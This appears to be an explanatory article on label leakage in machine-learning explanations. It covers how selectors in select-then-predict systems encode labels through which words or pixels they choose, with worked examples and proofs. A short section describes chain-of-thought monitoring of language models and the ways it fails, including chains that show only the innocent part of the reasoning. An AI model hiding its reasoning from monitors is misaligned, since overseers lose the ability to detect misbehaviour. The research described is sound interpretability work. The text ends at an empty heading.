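# How the choice of what an explanation shows can reveal the answer: label leakage in extractive rationales and chains of thought

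## Explanations that a prediction is computed from

In machine learning, an extractive rationale is a part of an input, such as a few words of a review or a patch of pixels in an X-ray, that a system selects and presents as the basis for its prediction. Label leakage occurs when the choice of what to show carries information about the answer beyond what the words or pixels themselves contain. The prediction may then be very accurate even though the rationale explains almost nothing. Leakage is most troublesome in systems that compute the prediction from the rationale alone, because researchers designed those systems to give explanations that people could rely on. A similar question arises for large language models, because many of them write intermediate text before they answer, and developers have begun to check that text for signs of misbehaviour.

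### Explaining a finished model

Many explanation methods start from an already trained model. LIME, one of the best known, varies the features of an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, *Hide&Seek*, 2026). The linear model is the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and its user cannot tell which cases those are.

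Even if an explanation model gives the same outputs as the original model, it may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations.

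Rudin's remedy is to use models simple enough to read, such as a three-rule list on age and past crimes that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Free text doesn't come with features like these. Critics found that attention weights, the scores by which many neural networks weight the words they process, are unfaithful explanations, though they had once looked like ready-made ones. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites them as a warning about models whose designers call them inherently interpretable. Some researchers who work on text kept the opaque networks but had them compute the prediction from an excerpt that a person can read.

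### Select, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed the design that later systems follow. It consists of two neural networks, which they called the generator and the encoder and which later authors often call the selector and the predictor. For a written review it works like this:

1. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. Sampling from these probabilities yields a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per word.
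2. The system hides every word whose entry is zero.
3. The predictor receives the remaining words and computes the rating from them.

In one of their examples, a reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look. The rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the predictor has to compute the rating from this phrase.

The training data contain ratings but no marked passages. Training adjusts both networks together to lower a single cost, which in slightly simplified notation is

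‖p(m ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

Here x is the review, m the mask, p the predictor and y the true rating. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each word's vector by its mask entry, so hidden words become zeros. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours unbroken phrases over scattered ones. The two λ values set the weight of each penalty. Because each word is either selected or not, the loss does not change smoothly with the selector's choices. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled several masks for each review and used their losses to estimate how to adjust the selector.

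Lei and colleagues worked with 1.5 million reviews from the site BeerAdvocate. In about a thousand of them, people had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence discussed. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a method based on attention. The selector's figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. These figures measure how often the selected words come from the relevant sentences, but they don't test what the predictor does with those words.

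The design has since spread beyond reviews. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examines versions that pick out pixels in handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and Ellinson and colleagues tested their version on credit records and gene data from breast cancers.

### What the construction guarantees

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used, and plausible if people find it intuitive. They argue that a select-then-predict system is faithful by construction, because the predictor sees only the excerpt and so can't have based its prediction on anything else. They make this claim about their own system, FRESH, whose parts they train separately, but the reasoning applies to all select-then-predict systems. It is also appealing because it gives a yes-or-no answer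 to whether an explanation is faithful, a question that usually lacks one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, considered the yes-or-no notion of faithfulness unrealistic and called for measuring it in degrees.

If s is the selector, the mask is s(x) and the prediction is p(s(x) ⊙ x). As long as the mask stays fixed, changing an unselected word cannot change the prediction, however complicated the predictor is. This guarantee is narrow, because it rules out only the direct influence of unselected words and does not show that every selected word mattered. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), whose system in *Why do you think that?* selects whole sentences, point out that a faithful sentence may still contain material irrelevant to the model.

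In use, though, the selector computes the mask from the entire input, so changing an unselected word can change the mask. The predictor also receives information about the mask through the pattern of blanks or the length of the excerpt. A hidden word can therefore affect the prediction by changing which other words the system shows.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a toy case in which a selector picks only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. Hu and Yu (2024) illustrate this with two beer reviews in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*. For the positive review "This beer poured out a beautiful clear dark gold color", the selector returns the first word, "This". For the negative review "The color of this beer was far from impressive", it returns the last word, "impressive". The predictor only needs to check whether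 the selected word came first or last in the text. As long as the selector can classify the full review correctly, the system makes no mistakes.

Its explanations are worthless. It gives "This" as the reason the first review is positive, and a word of praise as the reason the second is negative. Yet the training loss is as low as a usable rationale allows, because the error is zero and each rationale is only one word long. The six-word phrase about the ruby colour, which gives a real reason, would raise the loss.

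Removing the blanks would defeat this particular code, since a single word on its own has no position. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant that would still work. Its selector contains a complete classifier and returns the first word of the text for a positive verdict and the first two words for a negative one, so the predictor can tell the verdict from the number of words.

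Zheng and colleagues then make the trick harder to notice. The selector now returns the three most positive words in the text if its inner classifier outputs "positive", and the three most negative ones otherwise. Such a rationale would seem reasonable to a reader, and it is a defensible explanation of the predictor, which does receive those words. But it doesn't explain the system as a whole, because the inner classifier made the decision, and nobody can inspect that classifier or see the evidence it used.

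Real systems produce rationales that resemble the toy ones. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reproduces a scathing beer review from which a model of Lei and colleagues' type extracted "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no", but left out "pretty gross". The paper calls it degeneration when a rationale signals the label through trivial features such as punctuation or position. This one example does not prove that the selection encodes the label, and "cloudy" is a fair complaint about a beer. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* precisely defines when a selection conveys more than the selected words do, which is needed to decide such cases.

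Examining the selector more closely does not help much either. Zheng and colleagues trained two rationale models on sentences from film reviews, then swapped single words for near-synonyms, such as "story" for "narrative". When a swap left the prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes fell on words other than the one swapped. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, roughly what they would get by guessing. An unstable selector does not necessarily leak the answer, but people who cannot predict its choices are unlikely to notice if those choices encode it.

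### What people take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that a rationale needs to be more than faithful, in Jain and colleagues' sense, to show people what the system did. Drawing on social science, they observe that people explain behaviour by both its causes and the aims they attribute to whoever is acting, and that people do the same with machines. Someone who sees a highlighted passage assumes that the system used it in some recognisable way. Jacovi and Goldberg call the explanation aligned if the system's actual procedure fits that assumption.

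They identify two assumptions that a reasonable viewer might make about a highlight. The viewer might take it as a summary, which the system selected before making any decision and which contains everything the decision rests on. Or the viewer might take it as evidence, which the system selected afterwards to support a decision it had already made. Select-then-predict appears to provide a summary, but nothing in the design prevents the selector from first predicting a label and then selecting words that lead the predictor to the same label. The actual sequence is then predict, select, predict. In that case the highlight is not a neutral summary, because the selector's label determined its contents. It is not evidence for the predictor's decision either, because the predictor had not made one when the selector chose the words.

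This can go wrong in two ways. The first-word code is an example of what Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation, which carries information in a form the viewer would not think to look for. Using commas for one class and full stops for another would work as well. Jacovi and Goldberg call the second failure, which needs no code, the dominant selector. Their example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, because people also write "not disappointed". Suppose too that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and that people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can then classify the review as negative from "Iran" and pass on "disappointed". Since it passes on that word only when it has already classified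 the review as negative, the predictor can rely on the word completely. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" flips the prediction, although "Iran" was never in the rationale.

Such cases matter because a customer or a defendant may want to use highlights to dispute a decision, and a developer may want to use them to find out whether the model attended to the wrong passage or misjudged the right one. Jacovi and Goldberg compare two imaginary systems that both classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights the single word "nice", and the other highlights a selection of the reviewer's main points. If somebody claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the verdict, the first highlight can't be used to check the claim, because the selector may have considered sturdiness and then passed on only "nice". We can't tell whether the second highlight is safer, although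 it looks so, because that depends on the selector, whose workings are hidden.

Jacovi and Goldberg firmly reject asking for highlights that resemble human ones, arguing that a system that aims to persuade works against a user who wants to understand it. The Iran case and the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues support their argument, because in both the sensible-looking words hide the real decision.

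Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal reverses the order. A predictor classifies the full text, a selector then looks for a passage, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer on that passage alone. Because the prediction comes first, the selector cannot have caused it, and the highlight is designed to serve as evidence for it. However, the passage is no longer presented as containing everything the predictor used. Zheng and colleagues object that the rationale should come before the prediction. They also doubt what a classifier's output means on a sentence with many words missing, which is unlike the text it was trained on. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this second objection by including randomly masked texts in training.

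Five years later, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) still lists the dominant selector among six common faults of rationale systems. In the extreme case it describes, the selector signals the class by the kind of word it picks, so the predictor has no real reasoning to do.

### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that models produce such text when the prompt contains worked examples. It described the text as an interpretable window into the model's behaviour, but conceded that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. The model generates this text instead of selecting it from the input. Liu, Deng and colleagues draw the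 same distinction in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*. The model can normally still consult the question when it answers, so a chain of thought lacks even the narrow guarantee of select-then-predict. A chain-of-thought monitor, or CoT monitor, is a person or model that reads the chain to detect unwanted behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), writing about automated monitors in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect the chain to be informative. A standard transformer has to use the written text as working memory on hard enough tasks, and it often reasons in writing on easier ones anyway. They add that the chain may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways for monitoring to fail: the chain omits the relevant information, includes it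 in a form that readers cannot easily follow, or states it clearly but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion.

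## When a selection says more than the selected content

Sensible words in a rationale do not prove that the prediction relied on their content, as the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues shows, and odd words like "cloudy" do not prove leakage. To detect leakage, we have to compare two predictions of the label, one based on the selected words alone and one that also uses the fact that the selector chose them. The selection leaks the label if these predictions differ.

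### The definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath turn this comparison into a formal definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They treat an explanation as a pair, the mask and the selected values, either of which can carry information about the label. The values may be directly informative about the label, and the mask may depend on parts of the input that the selector hides.

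Take a set S of positions in the input. Let x[S] stand for the values at those positions, and let E be the event that the selector chose exactly S. Somebody who sees the explanation knows x[S] and also knows that E happened. The selector encodes if, for explanations that occur with a probability above zero,

P(y | x[S], E) ≠ P(y | x[S])

The left-hand side is the probability of label y among inputs that have these values at S and for which the selector chose S. The right-hand side is the probability of y among all inputs with these values at S, whatever the selector chose for them.

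Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two things. The selected values must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose S, because otherwise E adds nothing to them. Learning that it did choose S must also change the probability of the label. A selector that always shows the same positions never encodes, because it fails the first requirement, but those positions may be useless, so the absence of encoding doesn't show that an explanation is good.

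### A worked example with three bits

In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, the input is three independent fair bits, a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c itself.

Suppose the explanation is "a = 1". Half of all inputs with a = 1 also have c = 1, and for those the label is 1 with probability 0.9. For the other half, the label follows b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability is 0.5. The value of a alone therefore supports only the average, 0.7. But the selector shows a only when c = 1, so the selection also reveals the value of c, which the explanation leaves out, and a predictor that has adapted to this selector can use 0.9.

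We can express the difference in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A label with a probability of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.88 bits. This falls to 0.47 bits if we learn that the selector chose a, and rises to 1 bit if we learn that it did not. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.73 bits. The selection therefore supplies about 0.15 bits of information about the label beyond what the value of a provides. The result is the same for b and for values of 0. STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose for detecting encoding, includes a penalty based on this quantity.

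Showing c as well removes the problem. The selector then shows either a and c or b and c, and the value of c determines which pair it shows. The prediction still reaches 0.9, but the selected values now account for all of it.

### Three forms of encoding

Puli and colleagues collect three forms of encoding from earlier work and show that their definition covers each.

In encoding by position, the selected values can be irrelevant to the answer. For example, a system that distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a common cold might have a selector that reads the whole patient record, then shows the predictor the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it is not. Neither is related to pneumonia, but the predictor can infer the diagnosis from which one it receives, as accurately as from the full record. The first-word code for beer reviews works the same way.

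Encoding by prediction is harder to notice. In this form, which Puli and colleagues take from Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, the selector works like the disguised one of Zheng and colleagues: it shows the word that, on its own, most strongly suggests the label it has already predicted. Puli and colleagues illustrate it with film reviews built from two templates, which yield four sentences:

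- My day was terrible, but the movie was good.
- My day was terrible, but the movie was not great.
- The movie was not great, but the day was not great.
- The movie was terrible, but the day was not great.

Three of the four sentences have "terrible" as their fourth word, and two of those three are negative about the film. If all four sentences are equally common, the word alone makes a negative verdict two-thirds likely. If the selector shows "terrible" only when the verdict on the film is negative, the probability rises to 1. This holds even for the sentence about a terrible day and a film that was not great, where the highlighted word describes the day.

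The third form is the omission of a control-flow feature, an input (such as the bit c) that decides which other inputs determine the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* gives the example of a system that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are informative about the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that shows the relevant image but not the troponin value hides why that image was relevant, while its choice of image reveals whether troponin was abnormal.

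### Label leakage and feature leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines two kinds of leakage, both conditional on the values of the selected features. A selector has label leakage if knowing that it chose those features changes the probabilities of the labels, and feature leakage if knowing this changes the probabilities of the hidden values. The paper calls a selector free of leakage only if it has neither.

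Their example uses two independent fair bits, x₁ and x₂, whose sum is the label, so a perfect prediction should need both. The last column below, added to their table, lists the labels that remain possible for someone who knows the shown value but not how the selector works.

| x₁ | x₂ | Shown | Label | Possible from the value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
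| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 | 0, 1 or 2 |

The selector hides 62.5% of the values, but each row still gives the predictor a different input. The predictor can therefore recover the label and both bits without error. When it receives no values, both bits must be 0.

A selector avoids leakage under a simple condition, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(y | x[S], E) = P(y | x[S]) × P(E | x[S], y) / P(E | x[S])

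The selection leaves the label's probability unchanged exactly when the fraction equals 1, meaning the selector is equally likely to choose S whatever the label is. In the three-bit example with a = 1, the selector shows a in 50% of all cases but in 64% of those with label 1. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.64/0.5 gives the 0.9 found above. The same argument gives the condition for feature leakage if we replace the label with the hidden values. Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values in that selection.

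A single pair of inputs can therefore expose a leak. If two inputs have the same values at S, a leak-free selector must choose S equally often for both. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) in the table both have x₁ = 1, but the selector shows x₁ only for (1, 1).

*Don't be fooled* (2023) uses "label leakage" in another sense, for explanation methods that receive the class as well as the input. Such a method can pick features that predict the class better than the full input does. The paper proves that a method without access to the class cannot do this, because processing an input never adds information about the label. The selectors discussed here do not receive the class, so they can pass on information from values they hide, but they cannot make the label more predictable than the full input does.

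### Which definition is stricter

For inputs with finitely many possible values, label leakage as Oosterhuis and colleagues define it is equivalent to encoding as Puli and colleagues define it. Oosterhuis and colleagues set a stricter standard overall because they also ban feature leakage. For a selector that sees only the input, this second ban makes the ban on label leakage redundant, because choices that reveal nothing about the hidden values can't reveal anything extra about the label.

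A selector driven by noise can leak a feature without encoding the label. Suppose we add a fourth bit d to the three-bit example, unrelated to everything else, and the selector shows a when d is 1 and b when d is 0. The choice is then unrelated to the label, so seeing a = 1 still means a probability of 0.7. The selector therefore does not encode, as Puli and colleagues show with a similar case. But its choice reveals the hidden value of d exactly, which is feature leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues object to such leaks because a value that anyone can infer is not hidden. They also argue that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels correlate, but d does not correlate with the label.

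The stricter standard limits how a selector can use the input. Suppose a leak-free selector must show exactly one of the bits a, b and c. The probability of showing a may depend only on the value of a, and likewise for b and c, while the three probabilities must add up to 1 for every input. If changing a from 0 to 1 made the selector more likely to show a, it would have to become less likely to show b or c, even though their values had not changed. All three probabilities must therefore be constant. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this blind selection, and show that it is unavoidable for one-feature explanations whenever every combination of values can occur. A blind selector does best here by always showing a or always showing b, which supports 70% accuracy. If two bits can be shown, a selector can reveal c first and then a or b depending on c, and reach 90% without leaking. SUWR, the method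 Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, selects step by step in this way.

Ordinary highlighting can easily fail both standards. For example, a selector might always show the strongest word of praise in a review. If it shows "decent", we can infer that the review doesn't contain "superb", which lowers the rating we should expect. Few people would call that a secret code, but both definitions are yes-or-no, so this slight dependence falls in the same category as the pneumonia code. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for measuring faithfulness in degrees seems to apply to encoding as well, and the calculation in bits is a suitable measure.

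### How much a mask can carry

A mask can carry far more information than is needed to identify a label. The standard images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so the position of a single selected pixel can carry up to log₂ 784 bits, or about 9.6. Identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. *Have We Learned to Explain?* reports that L2X, a select-then-predict system whose two parts are trained together, classified digits with 96.0% accuracy from one selected pixel.

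With 784 pixel positions for ten digits, a selector has about 78 positions for each digit, and could use the choice among them to signal how certain it is. *Have We Learned to Explain?* describes the mask as an index the predictor uses to look up a whole set of class probabilities, without needing the pixel values.

A mask over text can carry even more information. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten words from a 100-word review, so the mask can carry about 44 bits, while a verdict of good or bad needs only one. If the ten words must form an unbroken phrase, there are 91 possible starting positions, or 6.5 bits. The penalties that Lei and colleagues placed on long and scattered rationales therefore reduce the mask's capacity but leave it well above what most labels require.

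These figures are upper limits, and a real selector may use little of the capacity. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured how much masks revealed in practice on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers applied existing explanation methods to a trained classifier, turned the results into masks, and trained a new network to predict the class from the masks alone. With the most revealing masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. These explanation methods were not trained jointly with a predictor, so masks can reveal the class even when no training has encouraged it.

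However, that 80% result does not measure the amount of encoding. Rong and colleagues also give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Any reasonable method will mark the object's pixels, and their location gives the answer. But if the explanation shows those pixels, their values already reveal that the object is there, so the choice of pixels adds nothing. Rong and colleagues attribute this shared information to the mask because they want to know how far it can distort tests that compare explanation methods. Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding counts only what the mask adds to the values.

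### Whether a missing control-flow feature is as serious as a code

Both the pneumonia code and the three-bit selector encode, but they would affect a viewer who doesn't know how the selector works differently. That viewer learns nothing about pneumonia from a patient's height. In the three-bit example, the same viewer could guess that the label equals the shown bit and be right 90% of the time, though they would expect to be right only 70% of the time. The selection also supplies less information in the three-bit example, 0.15 bits, compared with the 0.53 bits it would supply if a code by position reached 90% accuracy with irrelevant values.

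Ellinson and colleagues provide evidence that such a selector can get almost everything else right. They generated data with eleven features, in which the sign of the eleventh decides which of two formulas produces the label. INVASE, an earlier select-then-predict system, identified the eleventh feature as important in only about 51% of cases. Across the three versions of the task, it found between 83% and 90% of all relevant features. When they added the eleventh feature by hand wherever INVASE had missed it, that figure rose to at least 99.8%.

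But the missing feature may matter most to the person affected. In another experiment, Ellinson and colleagues used real records of credit-card customers with artificial labels, with the customer's age deciding which formula applied. An explanation that listed only bills and payments would not show a customer that age had determined which of them counted. Puli and colleagues illustrate the resulting confusion with a version of the three-bit example in which the label always equals the relevant bit. Suppose a = 0 and b = 1. When c = 0, the selector shows b = 1 and the label is 1. If c changes to 1, the selector shows a = 0 and the label becomes 0. The evidence and the answer have both changed although a and b have not, and a viewer can't find out why.

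There is also no sharp line between the two faults. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, the selector can omit the control-flow feature because each of its branches uses a different set of other features, so the set shown reveals the branch. Ellinson and colleagues show that the absence of the feature itself can also reveal the branch. They imagine a café whose profit depends on hot drinks below 20°C and mostly on cold ones above. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can treat a missing temperature as "warm". They then imagine an ice-cream seller who makes sales only at 25°C or above. If the selector hides the temperature on exactly those days, the omission encodes the label directly.

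Requiring explanations to be short can encourage such omissions even when the selector and predictor have not adapted to each other. Puli and colleagues prove that if a selector may show only one of the three bits, its best choice is to show a or b depending on c, even when the score uses only the selected values. They also construct an attention-based model that predicts as well as its data allow, but whose most heavily weighted input leaves out the control-flow feature. In the three-bit case, allowing one more bit in the explanation would fix the problem.

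Omitting a control-flow feature therefore seems less harmful than using a code for a doctor who wants evidence about a patient, because the image shown is still relevant. But the omission can be just as harmful as a code for someone who wants to challenge a decision or find an error in the system.

### Explaining the data and explaining a model

The label y in the definition of encoding can come from the world or from a model, and Puli and colleagues distinguish the two cases. To explain the data, we use the labels that occur in the world, such as which patients died. To explain a model, we keep the same inputs but take the labels from the model's output. *Have We Learned to Explain?* also allows either choice. Similarly, asking why people are arrested again is different from asking why COMPAS gave someone a high score.

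A selection can encode the model's label without encoding the true label. Suppose a selector predicts labels no better than chance, and shows the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. The position of the word completely reveals the system's output but gives no information about the true label, so a test that uses the true labels would find no encoding.

Conversely, a selector can encode the true label without encoding the model's output. This happens when the label follows the three-bit rule, the model always outputs the value of a, and the selector switches between a and b according to c. The selector does not encode the model's output because c has no effect on that output. It is still a poor explanation of the model, since half the time it shows a bit that the model does not use.

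Researchers do not always make clear whether they are explaining the model or the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* introduced EVAL-X, a test that judges an explanation by how well a separate model predicts the label from it. Hsia and colleagues make this point about EVAL-X, which they think has less to do with explaining the original model than with justifying the label. A doctor looking for signs of disease may want that justification, but a defendant disputing a score needs to know what the model did, which a test on true labels may not reveal.

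## Why joint training teaches selector and predictor a shared code

Nobody programs systems such as L2X or INVASE to signal the label through their choice of features. They can learn to do so because the objective that their training maximises often gives a code a better score than a genuine rationale.

### The joint objective

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, the objective that these systems share takes this form:

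E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

Here x is the input, y is the correct label, and s is the mask that the selector draws given x. The masked input m(x, s) is x with every hidden value blanked out, and q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label. The penalty R grows with the number of selected features, λ is its weight, and E is the average over the data and the selector's random draws. Lei and colleagues' loss has the same form but uses a squared error instead of the log-probability. INVASE penalizes the number of selected features, while L2X fixes it in advance.

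The formula scores a prediction the same way whether the predictor used the selected values or the pattern of blanks. The average log-probability is highest when the predictor outputs the true probability of each label given everything it receives. If the blanks reveal the mask, that probability is P(y | x[S], E), the left-hand side of the definition of encoding, rather than P(y | x[S]). The predictor therefore learns to use whatever the selection reveals about the label, and the selector scores better when it reveals more. If a code and a genuine rationale support equally good predictions, the penalty favours the one with fewer features.

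### One feature is enough

Lemma 1 in *Have We Learned to Explain?* shows that a jointly trained system, at its optimum, encodes the label by selecting at most one feature per input. The lemma assumes that the input determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that every additional feature raises the penalty.

The proof works by counting masks. With D features, D different masks show exactly one feature and one shows none, so each class can have its own mask. The selector classifies the full input and outputs the mask for that class, and the predictor looks up the class from the mask. The predictor then assigns probability 1 to the correct class, so the log-probability reaches its maximum, zero. A system that shows two or more features can't predict any better, and its penalty is larger.

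With ten equally common digits, the selector could show a blank image for one digit and a different single pixel for each of the other nine, an average of 0.9 pixels per image. A rationale that traced each digit's strokes with 50 pixels would score 49.1λ lower, even if it also led to perfect predictions. L2X's one-pixel classification of digits comes close to this optimum.

The lemma allows the one selected feature to be meaningful. If a single word determined the label, showing that word would also be optimal. But when the label depends on several features together, no single value can determine it, so only a code can reach the optimum.

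Lemma 3 in the same paper extends the argument to labels that the input leaves uncertain. Each mask then stands for a set of class probabilities. A 784-pixel image has 785 masks with at most one selected pixel and 307,721 with at most two, so selecting no more than two pixels is enough to distinguish over 300,000 such sets.

### Leaving out the feature that decides

Lemma 2 in *Have We Learned to Explain?* assumes that the data follow a decision tree in which control-flow features determine the branch and a different set of features determines the label at the end of each branch. The optimum then leaves out the control-flow features.

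The proof compares two systems. One shows the control-flow features and the features at the end of the branch, and the other shows only the features at the end. The systems predict equally well, because the set shown already reveals the branch, but the one that omits the control-flow features has a smaller penalty.

In the three-bit example, c determines whether the label depends on a or b, and the label equals that relevant bit with probability 0.9. If the selector shows c and the relevant bit, the label has a remaining uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the score is −0.47 − 2λ. If it leaves c out, the predictor can still infer c from which bit is shown, so the score is −0.47 − λ, which is higher for any positive λ.

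A predictor that used only the shown value would output 0.7 where the true probability is 0.9. Its average loss would be 0.64 bits, so showing c would improve the score whenever λ was below about 0.17. Joint training removes the incentive to show c, because the predictor learns c from the selection itself.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* tested the lemma on the same kind of eleven-feature data that Ellinson and colleagues later used. Three jointly trained systems selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the system and the version of the task, whereas the lemma predicts 0%. The paper attributes INVASE's departure from the prediction to incomplete training. If so, training INVASE more successfully would make its explanations worse. The paper attributes L2X's departure to its fixed number of selections, which sometimes left room for the deciding feature without penalty.

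Ellinson and colleagues prove a similar result under weaker conditions. They do not limit the number of classes, as Lemma 1 does, or require a different set of features at the end of each branch, as Lemma 2 does. Their theorem also covers numerical outputs. It applies to any feature that affects the label only through the range its value falls in, like the temperature in their café example.

Their proof starts with a system that always shows this feature, then lets a blank stand for one of the ranges, as in the café. The predictions stay the same, but the altered system scores better because it shows one feature fewer on inputs in that range.

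The hidden range can be the most common one. If 80% of days are warm, the café's selector can hide the temperature on all of them without losing accuracy. In the eleven-feature data, the deciding feature is positive in half the cases and negative in the rest, so this code would hide it 50% of the time. INVASE's selection rate of about 51% in the tests by Ellinson and colleagues fits the theorem well, as does L2X's rate of about 58%. But these rates don't establish that the systems hid the feature on one side of zero and showed it on the other.

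Ellinson and colleagues also caution that their theorem only proves that such a solution exists. Training may fail to find it, or may find another code that omits the feature even more often. The latter may have happened with INVASE in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, where it selected the feature in only 38% to 47% of cases.

### How a code can start by chance

The lemmas describe the best possible scores, but they don't explain how two randomly initialized networks come to share a code. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces the origin to how training samples its data. Let Z be the rationale, Y the label and g the selector with its current settings. The selector chooses every rationale used in training, so the pairs of rationales and labels follow P(Y, Z | g) rather than P(Y, Z), the distribution in the data, which earlier work had assumed. A pattern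 unrelated to the label in the data can therefore be related to it among the pairs that a particular selector produces.

Suppose every review contains a full stop and half the reviews are positive. The presence of a full stop then gives no information about the label. Now suppose an untrained selector happens to pick the full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Of the rationales consisting of a full stop, 60% come from positive reviews, so the predictor learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence for a positive label. Picking the full stop then lowers the loss on positive reviews and raises it on negative ones. The selector's next update therefore increases the imbalance, which strengthens the predictor's association between full stops and positive labels.

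This process requires no intent to communicate, because each network only adjusts its own settings to reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues show a positive review of a beer's appearance for which a trained system returned only a full stop as the rationale, although they say they picked this example by hand.

The difference between P(Y | Z, g) and P(Y | Z) is essentially the one that defines encoding. Cleaning the data can't remove it, because the selector creates the correlation during training. Liu and colleagues used a version of the beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had already removed misleading correlations.

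Liu and colleagues tested whether a predictor would learn from meaningless selections by removing the prediction term from the selector's objective. The selector then learned only to pick about 10% of each beer review, in effect at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the aroma labels. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to rely on meaningless patterns.

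However, the 95% did not carry over to the validation reviews, which the predictor had not seen in training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which simple patterns encourage. If the selection had been reliably linked to the label, the predictor should have done well on new reviews. It may instead have achieved much of the 95% by memorizing individual reviews. The training set held about 30,000 reviews averaging 144 words, and 14 words are often enough to identify one of them.

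The 58% is also hard to interpret, since a model trained on full reviews may do badly on fragments simply because fragments are unfamiliar. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on a random 10% of each review reached 65.7% on labels for appearance. The task is different, but the result suggests that random fragments contain somewhat more evidence than the 58% implies.

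The experiment therefore supports only part of the account. It shows that a predictor will learn whatever distinguishes the fragments in its training data, but it can't show the selector strengthening such a pattern, because this selector received no feedback from the predictions.

Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence by attacking ordinary, jointly trained systems. They trained another network to pick words from a review that would make the predictor output the opposite label, and it succeeded very often. For example, if the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of praise, the attacking network can pick a full stop from a negative review. But a negative review may also contain real praise, so a successful attack does not always expose a meaningless pattern.

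### Why a bad choice persists

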